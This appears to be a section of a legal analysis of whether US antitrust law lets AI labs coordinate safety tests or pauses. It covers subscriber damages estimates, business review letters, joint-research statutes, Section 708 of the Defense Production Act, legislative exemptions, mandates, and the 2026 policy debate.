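The antitrust risk of using outside evaluators, as Amodei proposed, depends largely on who receives their results. If Anthropic invites an organisation such as METR to watch its training and report on whether it keeps its own promises, METR is checking one company's policy. If METR watched all the leading labs and told each one whether the others had slowed down, it would be monitoring an agreement for them. Evaluators could avoid most of this problem by publishing their findings or sending them to a government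 office, as long as they left out details of unreleased models.

### How much would subscribers have lost?

Suppose a court found that an unlawful pause had lasted six months, and that 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month had received 10% less value than they should have. They would have paid 10 million × $20 × 6 = $1.2 billion, so their loss would be $120 million. Antitrust damages are trebled, so the award would be $360 million, or $36 per subscriber. Any one of the companies could have to pay the whole sum, including the part owed to its competitors' customers, because antitrust conspirators are each liable for all the damage.

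The hard part of this calculation is estimating the 10%. An economist working for the subscribers might start from METR's finding, which Felstead cites, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If the pause had lengthened the doubling time to five months, the longest tasks models could complete alone at the end of the six months would be about 19% shorter than without the pause. The average shortfall over the six months would be close to 10%.

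That estimate assumes a subscription's value is proportional to the length of the longest programming task the model can do. This may be roughly true for a programmer. But someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not have noticed the last three models, and would have lost nothing by waiting for the next one. The labs would use such differences to argue that the subscribers don't belong in one class.

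The economist would also have to estimate how fast AI would have improved without the agreement. Plaintiffs often compare conditions before and after a conspiracy began, but that method could fail here. Amodei said that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer, so models might improve faster after September than before it even if the labs were holding back. The subscribers could instead compare the four companies with labs outside the alleged pact, such as Meta, but those labs have different staff, computing power and customers.

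Some of the slowdown would have happened anyway, because labs sometimes delay models for their own reasons. Anthropic's six-week delay would not count towards damages if the company had chosen it alone. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to let cable subscribers sue as a class because their economist's estimate combined the effects of four theories of harm, three of which the trial judge had rejected. AI subscribers would likewise need to separate the effects of the agreement from those of independent caution. If two-thirds of the lost value came from delays the labs would have chosen alone, the damages would fall from $120 million to $40 million before trebling.

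Once plaintiffs have proved that an antitrust violation injured them, courts let a jury make a reasonable estimate of the damages, because the defendants created the uncertainty about the amount. The *Buist* plaintiffs would have trouble proving that they had lost anything by the time they sued. They filed their complaint six days after Amodei's essay, when the pause, if there was one, had deprived each of them of at most a few days of slightly better answers. They are in a better position to seek an injunction, which requires them to show only a threatened loss.

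## Exemptions, clearance letters and mandates: the routes to lawful coordination

The subscribers in *Buist* argue that neither Congress nor any agency had authorised the labs to slow down together. American law provides several ways to get such authority. They differ in which plaintiffs they protect the labs against, and the stronger protections are harder to get.

| Route | Who grants it | What a lab gets | Suits by customers and states | Could it cover a pause? |
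|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | A statement that the department does not now intend to sue | Still open | In theory |
| Cooperative research statutes | Congress, in laws already in force | The rule of reason, and single damages after notification | Still open, for less money | No |
| Section 708 agreement | The president and the attorney general | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | Possible, but the defence should defeat them | Yes, if national defence requires it |
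| Specific exemption | Congress, in a new law | Whatever the law provides | Depends on the wording | Only if the law says so |
| Legal duty to stop | Congress or a state | No agreement for a plaintiff to attack | Should fail, unless labs go beyond the duty | Yes |

### Business review letters

Under a procedure dating from 1968, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge something they plan to do. They describe the plan in writing and supply the documents the department wants. Felstead lists three possible replies: the department does not presently intend to sue, it declines to say, or it will sue. He suggests that labs may have avoided applying because a refusal to answer would add to the uncertainty and make them fear an investigation. The procedure covers only future conduct, so the *Buist* defendants could not use it to clear anything they had already agreed to.

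The patent pool for MPEG-2, a video compression standard used in DVD players and digital televisions, is an example of a successful application. Makers of these devices needed to license patents from many owners. Nine of the owners, including Sony, Philips and Columbia University, proposed to pool 27 patents and license them together through a new company, MPEG LA. Joel Klein, the acting head of the antitrust division, replied in a letter of 26 June 1997 that the department did not intend to challenge the plan.

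Klein's main reason was that the patents were complements, meaning a manufacturer needed all of them. If a DVD player can't work without patents A and B, its maker can't choose between them on price, so licensing them together removes no competition. If A and B were two ways of doing the same job, the maker would normally pick the cheaper one, and a pool would take away that choice.

The pool's safeguards resembled the ones that courts had imposed on ASCAP, but the patent owners accepted them before anyone had sued. An independent expert decided which patents were essential to the standard, after a search of about 8,000 patent abstracts. MPEG LA had to offer the licence to every manufacturer on the same terms. Each owner could still license its patents separately, and manufacturers could develop competing technologies.

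Klein's distinction between complements and substitutes is useful for AI labs. One lab's test for biological risk and another's test for hacking ability are complements, because a careful developer would want to run both. The labs' next models are substitutes, because customers choose between them. A shared set of tests would therefore make a much better application than an agreement about when to train or release those models.

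The protection is limited, though, because a letter states only the department's intention at the time and does not prevent it from suing later. In 2015 the department cleared a patent policy of the IEEE, an engineering association that sets standards for Wi-Fi, and in 2020, under a new administration, it said its own letter was out of date. The department has never brought criminal charges over conduct that a company fully disclosed and that the department said it did not intend to challenge, which should reassure executives worried about prison.

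The 1997 letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. In 2010 the software company Nero sued MPEG LA, alleging that MPEG LA had maintained its monopoly by adding nonessential patents. A federal court dismissed the case, but the letter had not stopped Nero from bringing it.

The government can issue clearance letters quickly when it wants to. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of getting the information it needed. That July it cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, as long as they did not exchange prices. Labs that wanted to test each other's unreleased models could ask for similar treatment. The European Commission also gives informal guidance on new questions, and in 2025 it cleared a plan by port operators to buy electric equipment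 together.

### Registering joint research

In the early 1980s, American computer and chip companies worried about Japanese rivals, whose government encouraged them to do research together. The American companies said the fear of treble damages discouraged them from doing the same. Congress responded in 1984 with a statute on joint research, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that write standards in 2004.

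The companies send the Justice Department and the FTC a notice within 90 days of signing their agreement. The notice names the members and describes the project's aims. The government publishes a summary, but the project needs no approval.

Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, even if it has not filed a notice. Filing limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. If customers proved losses of $120 million, a registered venture would owe them $120 million instead of $360 million. Both protections also apply under similar state laws. A venture can recover its legal costs from a plaintiff who brings a frivolous case. Plaintiffs can still sue and ask a court to stop the project.

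Felstead thinks these statutes probably cover labs that jointly design methods for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) or exchange technical benchmarks. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, filed a notice in 2020. Labs would be wise to sign a contract first, because the rule-of-reason guarantee applies to companies "making or performing a contract", and an informal exchange between safety teams might not qualify.

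If several labs built a shared model for safety testing, a court might regard that as production. Their liability would then be limited to single damages only if their main production facilities were in the United States, so the location of the data centre could matter.

The 2004 amendment has a gap that would matter more to AI labs. It protects the organisation that writes a standard, provided it has an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, but not the companies that take part. If five labs set up a body to write a common test and a start-up sued over the result, only the body could limit the damages it owed.

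None of this helps with a pause on training, because the statutes exclude both agreements that restrict what members sell and most limits on the research that members do outside the venture. A joint halt to training is a limit on outside research. Felstead proposes an exception for output restrictions that respond to a specific danger, with a transparent procedure, a time limit and a right of review. For the statutes to cover a pause, Congress would also need to amend the exclusion for outside research.

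### Agreements for national defence

An agreement between rivals is not lawful just because the government knows about it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price said that federal officials had gone along with it. The Supreme Court answered that officials who knew about such programmes and "winked at them" could not give anyone immunity. The labs that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 are in the same position, because a president's approval does not by itself change the antitrust laws.

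Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives the president a formal way to protect an agreement between competitors. Congress passed the Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Under the current version, the government and the companies have to go through these steps:

1. The president, or an official with delegated authority, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence.
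2. Companies draft the agreement at meetings that a federal official chairs, with a full transcript.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

A company that follows the agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims under federal and state law. Customers can still sue, but they should lose if the company proves that the agreement covered its actions. The defence fails if the customers show that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

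The government used Section 708 in 2020 to let manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic, and has long used it to arrange for commercial ships to carry military cargo. These agreements aimed to increase the supply of what the government needed, whereas a pause would restrict supply. Still, the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could argue that it covers an agreement to hold back models able to attack power grids. It would be harder to argue that the Act covers a general limit on the speed of AI progress.

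Felstead mentions Section 708 only as a subject for future work. Section 708 deserves more attention, because it is the only existing route that would give labs a defence against private and state claims if they agreed to pause. But using it requires a president who wants the agreement, and the current administration has been hostile to the idea of an exemption.

### A specific exemption

Congress can also exempt a particular kind of agreement from the antitrust laws. After the case about financial aid at MIT and the Ivy League, a 1994 law let universities agree on common principles for awarding aid, but only if they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. Congress extended the exemption several times before it lapsed in 2022.

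In January 2022, former students sued 16 universities, and later a seventeenth, alleging that some had favoured wealthy applicants and so did not qualify for the exemption. The universities denied it, but by early 2024 ten had agreed to pay a total of $284 million. A conditional exemption can therefore leave companies arguing for years about whether they met the conditions. An AI exemption that applied only to "genuine" safety work would invite similar disputes. One that applied to models above a stated score on a named test would be easier to follow, but would more easily become outdated as models improved.

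The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, modelled on the law that protects the sharing of information about cyber threats. As Felstead quotes it, the May 2025 draft would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate it. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead thinks the proposal has considerable merit.

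The draft would settle most of the doubts about sharing jailbreaks and dangerous-capability results. It probably wouldn't protect a pause, because only a very generous reading would treat an agreement to withhold a model as exchanging information or giving assistance. Congress would also need to specify whether the exemption covers state antitrust law, as the cybersecurity statute's exemption expressly does. If the new exemption didn't, labs could escape federal claims but still have to defend themselves against state attorneys general.

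### A legal duty to stop

If the law orders every lab to stop training when a model fails a test, the labs do not need to agree on anything. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution because obeying a binding law is "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), when landlords argued that the city's rent controls were price fixing. The Court held that the landlords had not conspired with anyone by charging the rents the city imposed.

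A mandate protects labs from antitrust liability only for conduct it requires. Suppose a law forbids labs to release any model that scores above 10 on a biological-weapons test. If the labs agree to withhold models that score above 5, the law does not protect that stricter agreement.

It also matters who writes the rule. In 1933 Congress let industries draft their own codes of fair competition. The codes became law once the president approved them, and they exempted the companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down two years later, partly because Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power. Congress could ask labs for technical advice, but it should choose the threshold itself or give an agency clear instructions for choosing it.

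A state such as California could impose a duty too. If it merely approved an agreement the labs had written, the agreement would be protected from antitrust law only if the state had clearly adopted the policy as its own and actively supervised it. California failed that test in 1980 because it enforced wine prices without checking whether they were reasonable.

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for federally mandated tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November he also called for "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from taking over the whole job of designing their successors. Members of Congress have proposed laws that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had passed by early December 2026.

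### The fight over guidance and exemptions in 2026

Until December 2024, labs could at least consult the Justice Department and FTC's guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed that an agreement was lawful. One applied if the collaborators had no more than 20% of the market. Another applied to joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. Two labs out of five could have met this condition, but all five together could not, because no independent efforts would have remained. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped the frontier labs much, and neither covered agreements that are illegal per se.

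The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal, as Felstead points out. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them, and several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work by AI labs. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new version should contain. Several wanted the safety zones back, and one explained that clear limits make it easier to advise clients. The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December.

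Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it was lost in negotiations. The effort received little attention until Amodei published his September essay asking for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

The response in Washington was hostile. On 15 September, three days after the essay appeared, Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. Two Republican senators criticised the idea the same day, according to Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (2026). By October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators,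 and the Trump administration had dismissed their request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors from catching up with a company.

Law360 described the companies' request as a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had asked for much less in his essay. A waiver for conversations would let labs discuss what a safe pace might be without fear that the meeting itself would become evidence against them, but it would not let them promise each other to keep to that pace. Some of the disagreement may come from people arguing about two different proposals.

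The two requests are compatible, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. A company that thinks AI is moving too fast could reasonably want both a law and permission to coordinate until Congress passes one. But companies with an exemption might lose interest in the law, since they could set their own limits and change them when they liked.

Critics are partly right that a pause could give the leading labs a moat. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A pause among the leaders would preserve their order, but it would help companies outside the agreement. If a start-up is six months behind and the leaders stop for three, it can cut the gap to three months. The leaders would gain a moat only if outsiders had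 to obey the same limits or pay for the same expensive tests. That is more likely under a law than under a voluntary pause, so the critics' argument applies at least as strongly to regulation.

The EU's competition chief was no more encouraging, arguing in September that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At about the same time, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed safety collaborations before judging them. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which could still fine the labs for an agreement that affected customers in Europe.

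Some opponents of an exemption still support safety talks between the labs. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides what they consider real leadership. Felstead, who is much more sympathetic to the labs, also rejects a general exemption. He wants a narrow mechanism for safety work, with conditions that stop it from becoming a cover for ordinary collusion.

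The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its experts in November how antitrust law should treat rival AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities (*The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*, 2026). Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help, and some specifically recommended business review letters. One warned that industries have a long record of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred government regulation, saying the leading developers had shown they could not be relied on to protect the public.

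One respondent warned that agencies issuing guidance would have to weigh lost competition against public safety, which the Supreme Court's decision on the engineers' bidding ban arguably does not allow. The respondent still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

The objection is stronger than the respondent's conclusion. Agencies can issue guidance on how they will treat joint tests or incident reports, which courts would probably judge under the rule of reason anyway. But guidance can't make a mutual pause lawful if a judge considers the pause illegal per se, and customers could still sue. The size of the majority is also unclear, because the Chamber published selected answers without saying how many experts had replied.

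Guidance may also last only as long as the administration that issued it. A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Labs that started a two-year project in 2027, relying on an agency's promise, would finish it under the next president.

### Could labs copy the music decrees?

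Courts let the collecting societies ASCAP and BMI keep selling joint licences under consent decrees, which gave customers an outside judge, guaranteed access and a way to deal directly with songwriters. Labs can't apply for a consent decree, because the government has to sue first. A decree also wouldn't stop subscribers from suing, just as ASCAP's didn't stop CBS. But labs could write similar terms into their own agreement, as the MPEG-2 patent owners did, and Congress could require such terms in an exemption.

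**Freedom to act alone** would be easy to include in a testing agreement. Each lab could run extra tests, use different ones or release a model that had done badly on the common test. The same freedom would cause trouble in a pause, because the labs couldn't rely on one another if any of them could restart whenever it liked. They could require 30 days' public notice before a restart and let everyone restart on the same day. The pause would then be more stable, because no lab would gain a head start by leaving. But the labs would also lose their main commercial reason to leave, and a court might conclude that they were free to compete only in theory. Before 1950, ASCAP's members could likewise license cinemas directly but had almost no practical way of doing it.

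ASCAP must license anyone who applies in writing. A safety body could similarly give every developer the same access to its tests, at fees that a small company can afford. It could not share everything so openly, because a hostile government could apply for a collection of working jailbreaks. The body would need to screen applicants for such material, which would give its members a chance to exclude competitors. Published criteria and a quick appeal to someone outside the industry would reduce that risk.

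The **outside arbiter** is harder to copy. Someone other than a competitor should decide whether a model has failed a test. Amodei wants outside evaluators in each lab and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to the government, while an organisation like METR depends on the labs for access. A panel appointed by a public agency would be closer to the rate court. It would have to work much faster than that court, where the dispute over ASCAP's fee for Pandora lasted until the licence had nearly expired.

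A judge who sets a music fee can look at what similar customers pay, but even a fast panel would have no market evidence of how much risk of a biological attack is reasonable. Congress or a regulator would have to set a threshold before the panel could judge whether a model exceeded it.

**Periodic review** is simple to write into an agreement, but a safety agreement would need much shorter intervals than the music decrees. In 2021 the Justice Department recommended reviewing those decrees every five years. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, as METR has found, it will grow about 33,000-fold in five years, compared with less than threefold in six months. A safety agreement should probably expire after six months or a year unless its members can justify renewing it. Automatic expiry is safer than a scheduled review because an agency can neglect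 a review, as seems to have happened with the music decrees in 2026.

The decrees' most useful feature is that a radio station disputing its fee can play the music while the court decides, and the court can adjust the payment afterwards. Labs could not handle a disputed safety test this way, because no later ruling could undo the harm if a lab released a dangerous model during the dispute, or restore the months of use customers lost if it held back a safe one.
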